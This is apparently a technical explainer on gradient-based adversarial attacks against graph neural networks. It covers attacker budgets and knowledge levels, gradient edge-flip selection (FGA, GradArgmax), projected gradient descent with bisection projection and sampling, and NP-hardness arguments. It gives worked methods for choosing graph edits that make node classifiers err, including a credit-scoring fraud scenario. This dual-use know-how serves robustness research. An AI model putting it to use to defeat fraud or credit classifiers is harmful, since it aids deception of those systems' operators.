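# Gradient-based white-box and gray-box attacks on graph neural networks

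## Graph neural networks, the attacker's budget and the attacker's knowledge

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. It computes a prediction for each node from the features of that node and nearby nodes. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph, such as adding or deleting a few edges, that makes the network err. Gradient-based attacks choose the change by differentiating the network's loss, a measure of its error, with respect to the graph. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give credit scoring as an example of where this could matter. If a model rates people partly by the credit of their contacts, a criminal has reason to connect with strangers on Facebook or LinkedIn, and can do so easily.

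### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

Most of the experiments concern node classification, usually on citation networks. In Cora, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation link between two papers, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven classes. A paper's features record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, list 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 word features for Cora. For Citeseer, which is usually used alongside Cora, they list 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 3,703 word features and six classes. They trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, which is 140 papers in Cora, or about 5 percent. In this setting, called transductive, the model also has access to the words and links of all the other papers during training, but not to their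 labels.

Two results reported on "Citeseer" may come from rather different graphs and rather differently trained models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) kept only the largest connected component of each graph, which cut Citeseer to 2,110 papers and 3,757 links. They also replaced Cora with a variant, Cora-ML, which had 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. They gave labels to 20 percent of the nodes, half for training and half for deciding when to stop training.

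The model that attackers have most often chosen is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). Its input is the adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, together with the feature matrix $X$, one row per node. The GCN first adds a link from every node to itself, $\tilde A = A + I$, so that a node's own features count. It then scales each entry by the degrees of the two nodes concerned:

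$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}},$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one. This $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. One layer of the network turns the current node representations $H^{(l)}$ into new ones:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\hat A\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Multiplication by $\hat A$ mixes each node's representation with those of its neighbours, the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ recombines the features, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The standard version has two layers and ends in a softmax, which turns each node's scores into probabilities that sum to one:

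$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

The entry $Z_{ic}$ is the probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\ln Z_{i,y_i}$ over the labelled nodes, where $y_i$ is the true class of node $i$.

Graph neural networks get much of their accuracy from the links between nodes. Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5 percent of test papers correctly on Cora and 70.3 percent on Citeseer. When they removed the adjacency matrix and left the network with only the papers' words, accuracy fell to 55.1 and 46.5 percent. Citation links help because linked papers tend to share a topic, a property known as homophily. Li, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, found that more than 70 percent of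 edges joined nodes of the same class in each of five datasets. They also observed that existing attacks mostly add edges between nodes of different classes, which weakens the homophily the network relies on.

### What a single edge can do

Adding one citation link can change a paper's predicted label. Take a paper $v$ with one link, to a paper $u$ that has no other links. Then $\tilde d_v = \tilde d_u = 2$, and a single averaging step gives the words of $v$ and $u$ a weight of 1/2 each. Suppose the words of each paper favour the true class by one point over its closest rival. The weighted sum is +1, and $v$ gets the right label. Now an attacker links $v$ to a paper $w$ from another field, which already had one link and whose words favour the rival class by three points. Both $\tilde d_v$ and $\tilde d_w$ become 3. The weights are now 1/3 for $v$, about 0.41 for $u$ and 1/3 for $w$, so the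 sum is $0.33 + 0.41 - 1 \approx -0.26$ and $v$ gets the wrong label.

The same link would have little effect on a paper with thirty neighbours. If each neighbour has two links and scores one point higher for the true class, the sum after the attack is still about +2.8, because $w$ supplies only about 3 percent of the total weight instead of 31 percent. Sparse graphs are therefore easy to attack, and citation graphs are sparse. By Kipf and Welling's counts, the average Citeseer paper has fewer than three links.

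The margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, changed sign in the example. In a real two-layer GCN, a flip has further effects because information travels two steps. Zügner and colleagues derived the exact change for a simplified GCN without the ReLU, whose class scores are $\hat A^2 X W$. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ adds or removes the direct connection and opens or closes every two-step path that uses that edge. It also changes the degrees of $m$ and $n$, and therefore the weight of every other edge at those nodes. Their formula updates any entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time, so an attacker can score a candidate flip without recomputing the whole matrix.

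An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without altering that node's own features or edges, by altering something in its neighbourhood instead, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. This has no counterpart in attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker alters the same image that the model is meant to misclassify.

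*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) measured how often changing one edge per target node is enough to fool a GCN. It used 50 targets that the GCN had classified correctly, chosen to include both well-linked and poorly linked nodes. With the trained model held fixed, six published attacks made the GCN misclassify between 26 and 32 percent of the targets on Cora, and between 23 and 35 percent on Citeseer. A crude baseline that picks edges by node degree and feature difference, without using gradients, reached 13 percent on Cora and 15 percent on Citeseer, about half the rate of the published attacks.

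### The attack as an optimisation problem

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write the choice of edges in a form that most later work shares. Give every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$ that equals 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 if he leaves it alone. The perturbed graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S,$$

where $S$ collects the variables, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $C$ holds +1 for each pair without an edge and −1 for each pair with one. A flip thus adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. With $T$ for the set of nodes the attacker wants to mislead and $\Delta$ for his budget, the problem reads:

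$$\max_{S}\ \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_c Z_{ic}(A') \neq y_i\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \le \Delta,\quad s_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The sum counts misclassified nodes, and dividing it by the size of $T$ gives the misclassification rate. A count has no useful gradient, since it stays constant until a label flips and then jumps, so attackers replace it with a smooth loss. Xu and colleagues use either the cross-entropy loss, which the attacker increases, or the margin, which the attacker decreases until it reaches a chosen negative value $-\kappa$. With the margin loss, the attacker gains nothing by pushing a node past that value and can use the rest of the budget on other nodes.

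The best set of flips is hard to find because there are so many possible sets. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes. An attacker with a budget of one can try them all, and has only 2,707 candidates if restricted to edges at a single target. With a budget of five, there are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ possible sets of flips. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) states that the problem is NP-hard because it is a type of knapsack problem. NP-hard means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. This describes the worst case and does not determine how close a particular attack on a particular graph comes to the optimum. Gradient attacks avoid searching through the sets by letting each $s_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1, taking gradient steps, and converting the result back to whole flips.

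The budget can cover features too. Zügner and colleagues count every changed feature entry and every flipped edge as one unit:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

Feature changes are easier to analyze than edge changes. In the simplified GCN, once the rival class is fixed, each feature entry contributes separately to a node's score, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing it. Edges enter through $\hat A^2$ and through the degrees, and their effects interact. In a full GCN, which includes a ReLU, the gradient is only a local approximation for both features and edges. Attackers can also insert new nodes, using methods developed in a separate line of work.

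A budget is a poor measure of whether anyone would notice the change. Dai and colleagues note that adding many friends in a short time looks suspicious, as does befriending someone with no mutual friends, so they limit both the number of flips and the distance between the nodes an attacker may join. Zügner and colleagues require the perturbed graph to pass a statistical test for an unchanged distribution of node degrees, and they allow a new word in a paper only if it plausibly co-occurs with the words already there. Wang and colleagues assign each edge its own penalty for being changed. Xu and colleagues add none of these conditions, so attackers with equal budgets in two experiments may not be equally constrained.

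A targeted attack is aimed at a single node, such as the attacker's own account, and an untargeted or global attack is aimed at the network's accuracy as a whole. In a targeted attack, each target node typically has its own budget, and the attacker may change the target's own edges (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes (an influencer attack, in Zügner and colleagues' term). In a global attack, all nodes share one budget, and the flips chosen for one node can help or hinder the attack on another. The attacker also wants to raise the error on unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann either maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, in the hope that the error on unlabelled nodes also rises, or train a model to predict the missing labels and maximise the loss against those predictions.

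**Before or after training.** Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, put the two cases into one formula. Let $G$ be the clean graph with its features, $\hat G$ the perturbed one, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ a loss that is low when the attack succeeds:

$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\!\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\!\left(f_\theta(G')\right).$$

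If $G' = G$, the attack is evasion. The model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker changes only its input after training, so the weights stay fixed. If $G' = \hat G$, the attack is poisoning, and the model trains on the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate flip changes the weights as well as the input, so the attacker must solve one optimisation problem nested inside another.

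Evasion and poisoning overlap on a citation network, because the unlabelled papers are part of the training graph and changing one before training also changes what the model learns. Zügner and colleagues call evasion unrealistic in the transductive setting, since the operator has to train the model on the manipulated data anyway. That is fair for a graph that someone classifies once, but less convincing for a service that trains a model, keeps it for some weeks and applies it to a graph that users alter in the meantime. Evasion is still the cleaner test of an attack's ability to find harmful edges, because only the graph changes.

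### What the attacker knows

Every formula above requires evaluating the loss and its gradient on a given model. Whether attackers can do this depends on what they know. The table lists the three usual levels of attacker knowledge, as Jin and colleagues and most later papers define them. The victim is the model under attack.

| The attacker has | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
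| Graph and features | yes | yes | all or part |
| Training labels | yes | yes | usually not |
| Architecture | yes | sometimes | no |
| Weights | yes | no | no |
| Victim's true gradients | yes | no | no |
| Victim's outputs | yes | not needed | at most, by query |

Black-box attacks vary widely in what the attacker can access. Dai and colleagues distinguish three attackers: one who receives confidence scores, one who receives only the predicted label, and one who may query some samples but must attack others. Wang and colleagues' attacker queries the victim model for scores and knows the links of the node he controls. Some of the black-box attacks that Li and colleagues tabulate use only the graph and the features, with no model outputs.

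"Gray-box" is harder to interpret because it has two meanings. Wang, Li and Zhou define a gray-box attacker as one who knows part of the model's parameters and network structure. They write that this partial knowledge, like full knowledge, lets the attacker derive the true gradients and use them to find an "(almost) optimal" perturbation. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) likewise defines grey-box as limited access to the architecture or to a subset of the parameters. In most papers on attacks against GNNs, however, the gray-box attacker knows the training data but none of the weights. The attacker trains a surrogate model and uses its gradients in place of the victim model's. Jin et al., Li et al. and Ngo et al. use the term this way, as does *TrustGLM* (2025), a study of language models that work on graphs.

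Wang and colleagues' claim about true gradients is hard to accept as a general statement. In the two-layer formula for $Z$, the derivative of the output with respect to an edge contains both $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. An attacker who has only one of these matrices must estimate the other, so he can compute only an approximate gradient. The phrase "almost optimal" is also difficult to reconcile with the same paper's lemma on NP-hardness. Even a true gradient gives only the local slope of the loss, which may not lead to the best set of flips.

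Other papers use still other labels, so comparing papers by label alone will mislead. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey, requires only that a gray-box attacker have limited information. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) calls attacks through a surrogate "no-box" and treats them as a kind of gray- or black-box attack. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) calls the same procedure a "transfer-based black-box" attack.

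Whether an attack is white-box or gray-box depends on the attacker's access in a given experiment, so the algorithm's name alone is not enough to classify it. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes a table that lists projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of Xu and colleagues, as white-box, and Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) and Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) as gray-box. These labels describe how the algorithms' inventors used them. Ngo and colleagues, however, ran PGD on a surrogate, which makes it a gray-box attack in their experiments.

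From here on, gray-box means that the attacker knows the training data but not the victim's weights. The attacker computes gradients on a surrogate, which is a different function from the victim, so even with exact gradients, an edge flip that ruins the surrogate's prediction may leave the victim's intact. A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. If the attack fails, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. A gray-box attack can also fail because its flips work against the surrogate but not against the victim.

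## Deriving edge changes from the gradient of the loss

### One derivative for every possible edge

To find the single most damaging edge flip by trial, an attacker has to run the GCN once for every pair of nodes. Differentiation lets the attacker estimate the effects of all the flips together. The formula for $\hat A$ works for fractions as well as for zeros and ones, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry of $A$, including the entries for pairs that have no edge. Backpropagation, which is used in training to compute gradients for the weights, can compute all of these derivatives in one backward pass while the weights stay fixed.

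Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, built an attack on a single target node $t$ this way. They train a GCN on the clean graph, take the target's own cross-entropy loss, $L_t = -\ln Z_{t,y_t}$, and compute

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}, \qquad \hat g_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}+g_{ji}}{2}.$$

The averaged gradient $\hat g_{ij}$ combines the two adjacency matrix entries for an undirected edge because a flip changes both. A positive value means that strengthening the link between $i$ and $j$ would raise the loss, and a negative value means that weakening it would. The magnitude estimates how much the loss would rise.

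The attacker can't use many of the large gradients. A positive gradient means he should add an edge, which is impossible if the pair already has one, and a negative gradient means he should delete an edge, which is impossible if the pair has none. Chen and colleagues skip both cases and flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient. The numbers in the table are invented, and each gradient is the sum over the pair's two entries.

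| Pair | Edge now? | Gradient | Estimated change in loss from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| b | yes | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| c | yes | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| d | no | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Node pairs b and d have the largest gradients, but flipping either would make the classifier more confident in the right answer, so the attacker adds edge a instead.

A few months earlier, Dai and colleagues had proposed a closely related method, GradArgmax. They attach a coefficient to the message between every two nodes, equal to 1 if the nodes share an edge and 0 if they don't, and differentiate the loss with respect to these coefficients. The method can therefore be applied to any GNN that gathers messages from neighbours. The sign of the derivative again determines whether to add or delete an edge, and its size determines which pair comes first. Since every pair needs a coefficient, the computation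 required grows at least with the square of the number of nodes, and Dai and colleagues concede that the method can't scale to large graphs without further approximation. Their largest graph, of buyers, sellers and credit cards, has 2.4 million nodes and so about 2.8 trillion pairs. In their experiment on this graph, they allowed only the deletion of one edge within two steps of the target, which leaves few candidates.

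A gradient is useful for choosing edges only if it differs clearly between pairs of nodes. Dai and colleagues also attacked a network that predicts how many separate components a graph has. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, GradArgmax cut the accuracy of a version with three rounds of message passing from 98.2 to 64.6 percent. With four rounds, accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 95.8 percent, slightly less than under random flips, while a genetic algorithm using only the network's output scores cut it to 65.3 percent. They suggest that pooling is the cause, because the network's last step merges all nodes into one vector, so backpropagation spreads the gradient over every node and most pairs end up with similar values. GradArgmax did much better against node classifiers, which have no such step.

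### Flipping all at once or one at a time

With a budget of $\Delta$ flips, the attacker can take the $\Delta$ largest usable gradients from one backward pass and flip all those pairs together. Alternatively, the attacker can flip one pair at a time and recompute the gradient on the altered graph after each flip, which is slower. Chen and colleagues use this slower method in the Fast Gradient Attack, changing one link per iteration and building a new gradient matrix each time. Dai and colleagues also edit the graph edge by edge, but their formulas don't show whether they recompute the gradient between edits. Flipping a small batch before each recomputation is a compromise between the two methods.

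Recomputation matters because a derivative describes the graph as it stands, and each flip changes the graph. The following illustration is much simpler than a GCN but has the same kind of averaging. A node averages $n$ votes of +1, its own included, and an attacker links it to $k$ nodes that each vote −1. Its score is

$$\frac{n-k}{n+k}.$$

At $k=0$ the slope is $-2/n$. An attacker who extends that slope in a straight line expects the score to change sign at $k=n/2$. In fact it reaches zero only at $k=n$, because every new vote also enlarges the number of votes over which the node averages. For $n=10$:

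| Opposing links $k$ | Actual score | Straight line from $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

In a global attack, this mistake wastes edge changes. The attacker uses five on the node, assumes it is nearly misclassified, and moves on to other nodes, although the model still classifies it correctly with a third of the original margin.

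Recomputing the gradient after each flip removes most of the error. With $k$ opposing links in place, the slope is $-2n/(n+k)^2$, and the true effect of adding one more is $-2n/\big((n+k)(n+k+1)\big)$. The slope is therefore $1 + 1/(n+k)$ times the true effect, an overstatement of 10 percent for the first flip when $n=10$ and less for every later one. For a paper with a single citation link, $n=2$ and the overstatement for the first flip is 50 percent. Even a recomputed gradient is least accurate at nodes with few links, whose predictions are also the easiest to change.

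Later papers have made this complaint in general terms. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) argues that local gradient information is not a suitable measure of a flip's benefit to the attacker, and that GradArgmax evaluates each step using the current graph without reference to the original one. Liu, Luo and Wu (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, trace part of the error to the discreteness of edges. As part of their remedy, they sample discrete edges and select candidates in stages to limit computation. Any greedy attacker can take a version of the same precaution with little computation by shortlisting the fifty best pairs by gradient, running the GCN once on each of the fifty altered graphs, and keeping the flip that does the most damage. The choice among those fifty is then exact for one flip at a time.

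### Relaxing the flips

A greedy attacker never takes a flip back, even if later flips make it pointless. Xu and colleagues avoid early commitment by letting all the flips vary together as fractions and settling on whole edges only at the end. They start from the perturbed graph $A' = A + C \circ S$, with

$$C = \bar A - A, \qquad \bar A = \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top - I - A,$$

where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a matrix of ones and $\bar A$ therefore marks every pair that lacks an edge. The diagonal of $C$ is zero, so that nobody flips a node's link to itself. Because $S$ is symmetric, they keep only its upper half, a vector $s$ with $n = N(N-1)/2$ entries for a graph of $N$ nodes. (From here on, $n$ is this number of pairs.)

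The relaxation replaces $s \in \{0,1\}^n$ by $s \in [0,1]^n$. If $s_{ij} = 0.4$ for two papers without a citation link, $A'$ contains a link of strength 0.4 between them. If they do have a link, its strength drops to 0.6. No citation graph has such links, but the GCN's formula accepts them: the degree of a node becomes the sum of its link strengths, and everything else goes through as before. The attacker then solves

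$$\min_{s \in \mathcal S} f(s), \qquad \mathcal S = \{\, s : \mathbf 1^\top s \le \Delta,\ 0 \le s_i \le 1 \,\},$$

where $f$ adds up one of Xu and colleagues' two attack losses over the nodes. The cross-entropy enters with its sign reversed, so that a low value is good for the attacker, as it is with the margin.

Differentiating through $A'$ gives, by the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ij}} = C_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A'_{ij}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial A'_{ji}}\right).$$

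The factor $C_{ij}$ takes the place of Chen and colleagues' sign rule. A negative derivative now means that more of the flip lowers $f$, whether the flip is an addition or a deletion. At iteration $t$ the attacker takes a step of size $\eta_t$ downhill,

$$a = s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big),$$

and then moves $a$ to the nearest point of $\mathcal S$, which becomes $s^{(t)}$. Xu and colleagues ran 200 iterations with $\eta_t = 200/\sqrt t$, so that the steps shrink from 200 to about 14. Because the gradient is fresh at every step and the steps can be small, the attacker can follow a curve like the one in the voting example instead of a straight line drawn at its start. If he may change only the edges of certain nodes, he fixes all other entries of $s$ at zero and proceeds in the same way.

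### The projection

After a gradient step some entries of $a$ may lie below 0 or above 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The nearest permitted point solves

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12 \lVert s - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf 1^\top s \le \Delta,\quad 0 \le s_i \le 1.$$

Xu and colleagues attach a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, the dual variable, to the budget. It acts as a price per unit of flip. The Lagrangian is

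$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac12 (s_i - a_i)^2 + \mu s_i\right) - \mu\Delta,$$

and for a given $\mu$ it splits into a separate problem for each entry. Setting the derivative $s_i - a_i + \mu$ to zero gives $s_i = a_i - \mu$, and if that falls outside the interval, the nearer end of the interval is best. So

$$s_i = P_{[0,1]}(a_i - \mu),$$

where $P_{[0,1]}$ replaces negative numbers by 0 and numbers above 1 by 1. It remains to find $\mu$. The optimality conditions require $\mu(\mathbf 1^\top s - \Delta) = 0$, which leaves two possibilities. Either clipping alone brings the sum within the budget, and then $\mu = 0$, or the price is positive and the attacker spends the budget exactly:

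$$\sum_i P_{[0,1]}(a_i - \mu) = \Delta.$$

The left side is continuous and never rises as $\mu$ grows, so bisection can find the solution by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval that contains it and discarding the half that can't. Xu and colleagues start with the interval from $\min_i a_i - 1$, where every entry clips to 1, to $\max_i a_i$, where every entry is 0. Aburidi and Marcia repeat the derivation in *Adversarial Attack and Training for Graph Convolutional Networks using Focal Loss-Projected Momentum* but start the interval at 0, a tighter bound that works because bisection is needed only when $\mu$ is positive.

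Suppose the budget is 1 and a gradient step gives $a = (0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$. Clipping gives $(0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0)$, whose sum of 1.9 exceeds the budget, so the amount subtracted from every entry before clipping must be positive. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 0.9 finds this amount as follows.

| $\mu$ | Sum after subtracting and clipping | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.450 | 0.700 | lower the price |
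| 0.225 | 1.225 | raise it |
| 0.3375 | 0.925 | lower it |
| 0.28125 | 1.056 | raise it |

The values converge to $\mu = 0.3$, and about twenty halvings are enough for six decimal places. Subtracting 0.3 and clipping gives $(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$, whose entries sum to 1.

The third candidate had a positive value before the projection and is zero after it. Subtracting the same amount from every entry removes the weak candidates and keeps the strong ones in order, which is useful to an attacker who must settle on a few edges. Scaling all entries down in proportion would also satisfy the budget. *Bayesian Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhao and Sun, 2020) does this with its flip probabilities. On the clipped point above, scaling would give roughly $(0.47,\ 0.37,\ 0.16,\ 0)$, which keeps all three candidates positive and lies farther from $a$, at a squared distance of 0.32 compared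 with 0.28 for the projection.

In Wang and colleagues' version of the problem, flips have different costs $c_i$, and the attacker faces a limit on total cost as well as on the number of flips. The same argument then gives $s_i = P_{[0,1]}(a_i - \mu - \nu c_i)$, where $\nu$ is a second multiplier. A single bisection is no longer enough, because the attacker must find both $\mu$ and $\nu$.

The projection needs few resources compared with storing $s$. Pubmed, a citation graph with 19,717 papers, has 194 million pairs, and each needs a value and a gradient. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD) for such graphs. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) explains that the attacker updates only a random block of pairs in each iteration, keeps the promising entries, and replaces the rest of the block with a new random draw. All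 other pairs count as zero, so memory depends on the block size and not on the square of the number of nodes. However, a good flip may never enter the block.

### From fractions back to whole edges

A citation link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't submit a fractional value such as 0.6. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction $s_i$ as the probability of flipping pair $i$. They flip the pairs independently, repeat the draw 20 times, and keep the graph that does the most damage.

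In the worked example the vector is $(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$. A draw contains exactly one edge, which uses the budget of 1 as intended, with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. It contains both edges, which exceeds the budget, with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and neither with probability $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

Wang and colleagues state as a lemma that the expected value of the sampled vector equals the fractional vector, which is the definition of the expectation of a yes-or-no variable applied to each entry. The expected number of flips therefore stays within the budget, but an individual draw may exceed it. On Cora, a budget of 5 percent of the edges is 271 flips, so the number of flips in a draw has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{271} \approx 16$. If the fractions add up to the full budget and many of them are far from both 0 and 1, about half of all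 draws exceed the budget, typically by a few percent.

A fair attack therefore has to reject draws that exceed the edge budget. Xu and colleagues do this in their experiments, but their printed algorithm instead applies the budget to the fractions, which already satisfy it. Aburidi and Marcia's sampling procedure has no budget condition and returns the draw with the lowest attack loss. Since extra flips usually do extra damage, that rule favours draws that exceed the budget, which could account for part of a small advantage over a rival attack.

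In their own algorithm, Wang and colleagues instead round the $B$ largest fractions to 1 and the others to 0, where $B$ is the permitted number of flips. This never exceeds the limit, and in the example it returns the first edge every time. But the attacker can no longer try several combinations on the actual model, which is a drawback because fractions can be misleading in combination.

The expectation lemma holds for the edges but not for the loss. In the voting illustration, suppose there are two supporting votes and two candidate opponents, each with a fraction of one half. The relaxed score counts one opposing vote and comes to $(2-1)/(2+1) \approx 0.33$. Sampling gives no opponent a quarter of the time (score 1), one opponent half the time (score 0.33) and both a quarter of the time (score 0), so the average score is about 0.42. The relaxed attack therefore looks stronger than the average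 sampled one. This kind of averaging always errs in that direction, because each additional opponent lowers the score by less than the one before. Keeping the best of 20 draws compensates for the error, and may more than compensate, because each draw here has a one in four chance of bringing the score to 0.

Liu, Zhao and Sun treat every flip as a random variable from the start and limit the expected number of flips. In each iteration, they add random noise to the log-probability of each flip and pass the result through a steep S-shaped function, which pushes most values close to 0 or 1. They then differentiate through this operation, so the attacker measures the loss on graphs that resemble real ones throughout. On Cora, the attack raised the misclassification rate only slightly over ordinary PGD, from 28.0 to 28.2 percent. This suggests that sampling at the end already corrects much of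 the error introduced by fractional edge values.

### What follows from the derivation

The projection formula gives the unique nearest point in $\mathcal S$, up to the tolerance of the bisection, because squared distance is strictly convex and $\mathcal S$ is convex. The sampling is correct in expectation, in the limited sense just described. The derivation does not show that the attacker ends up with the best set of flips. Xu and colleagues introduce the sampling step by assuming that the solution of the relaxed problem is achievable, and they call the sampled result "near-optimal" without bounding how far it is from the optimum. Their loss curves flatten out over the 200 iterations, which shows that further steps have stopped helping, but this also happens at a poor local solution.

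A second illustration, again with invented numbers, has two possible flips $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, that change a node's margin by

$$-0.2a - 0.2b + 0.6ab.$$

Either flip alone lowers the margin by 0.2, but both together raise it by 0.2. A product like $ab$ arises in a two-layer GCN when, for example, the flips add the links $v$–$w$ and $w$–$x$, because the words of $x$ reach $v$ along that path only if both links exist.

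An attacker with a budget of two who flips everything at once makes both flips, because each has a derivative of −0.2, and leaves the node safer than before. If the attacker recomputes after flipping $a$, the derivative for $b$ is $-0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4$, so the attack stops with the margin 0.2 lower, which is the best result available. If PGD starts from $(0,0)$ and takes small steps, the two fractions rise together until both equal 1/3, where both derivatives vanish and the margin has dropped by only 0.07. This is a saddle point, and a slight inequality between the fractions would have sent one of them to 1 and the other to 0. Sampling can still find the best result, because a draw from $(1/3, 1/3)$ contains exactly one flip with probability 4/9, so at least one of 20 draws almost certainly does.

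With all the signs reversed, the expression becomes $+0.2a + 0.2b - 0.6ab$. Each flip alone now helps the classifier, and only the two together hurt it. The greedy attacker sees two positive derivatives and does nothing. PGD from $(0,0)$ steps to negative values, the projection returns it to $(0,0)$, and every graph sampled from there is the clean graph. Starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$, PGD would instead find derivatives of −0.1 and move to $(1,1)$, where the margin is 0.2 lower than on the clean graph. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, and the gradient at a bad starting point does not show that a better one exists.

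The global minimum of the relaxed problem would be a lower bound on the loss that any attack with whole edges could reach, because every such attack is also a point of $\mathcal S$. The point where PGD stops gives no such bound, because the loss of a GNN is not in general a convex function of $s$. The strongest guarantee in this line of work also assumes a convex loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the cumulative shortfall of their black-box attack against the best fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of queries, but they note that the actual loss is often non-convex and leave that case to future work.

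### Whether the problem is NP-hard

Papers in this field usually justify relaxation by saying that the exact problem is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues state the problem precisely in a lemma. The attacker may flip at most $B$ edges at one target node, and each flip has its own cost, with the total limited to $C$. Their whole proof is a one-sentence remark about the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which one chooses among items with given values and weights to maximize the total value within a weight limit.

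The attack's resemblance to the knapsack problem does not prove that attacking a GNN is hard, because some combinatorial problems with a limit on the number of items are easy. For example, one can pick the five largest numbers from a list by sorting it. To prove hardness, one has to convert an arbitrary knapsack problem into a graph and a network such that a solution to the attack would also solve the knapsack problem.

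The missing construction is short, though, at least for a small GCN. Take one layer, two classes and one feature, and let the weighted sum of the features be the margin. The target $v$ has feature 0 and one neighbour with feature $V$, which has no other links. For every knapsack item with value $p_i$ and weight $c_i$, add an isolated node with feature $-p_i$ and let $c_i$ be the cost of linking it to $v$. Make the deletion of $v$'s existing link cost more than $C$, and set $B$ to the number of items. Whatever the attacker chooses, every neighbour of $v$ has exactly one link, so all of them enter the sum with the same weight, and the margin of $v$ is

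$$\frac{V - \sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} p_i}{\sqrt{2\,\tilde d_v}}.$$

It is negative exactly when the chosen values add up to more than $V$. The attacker can fool the model if and only if some set of items is worth more than $V$ and weighs at most $C$. The lemma is therefore true, but the reason given in the paper is not enough on its own to prove it.

The difficulty in this construction comes entirely from the unequal costs. If every flip costs 1, the attacker can find the optimum by sorting the candidates by $p_i$ and taking the first few. Xu and colleagues assume equal costs, as do most experiments, so the knapsack argument doesn't show that the usual problem is hard. Knapsack is also among the easiest NP-hard problems. When the weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the number of items times the weight limit. On the citation graphs, Wang and colleagues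 used costs between 1 and 5 and a default limit of 25. A computer could solve a plain knapsack of that size, with costs rounded to whole numbers, in a fraction of a second, so if the attack is hard in practice, the reason must be the way flips interact.

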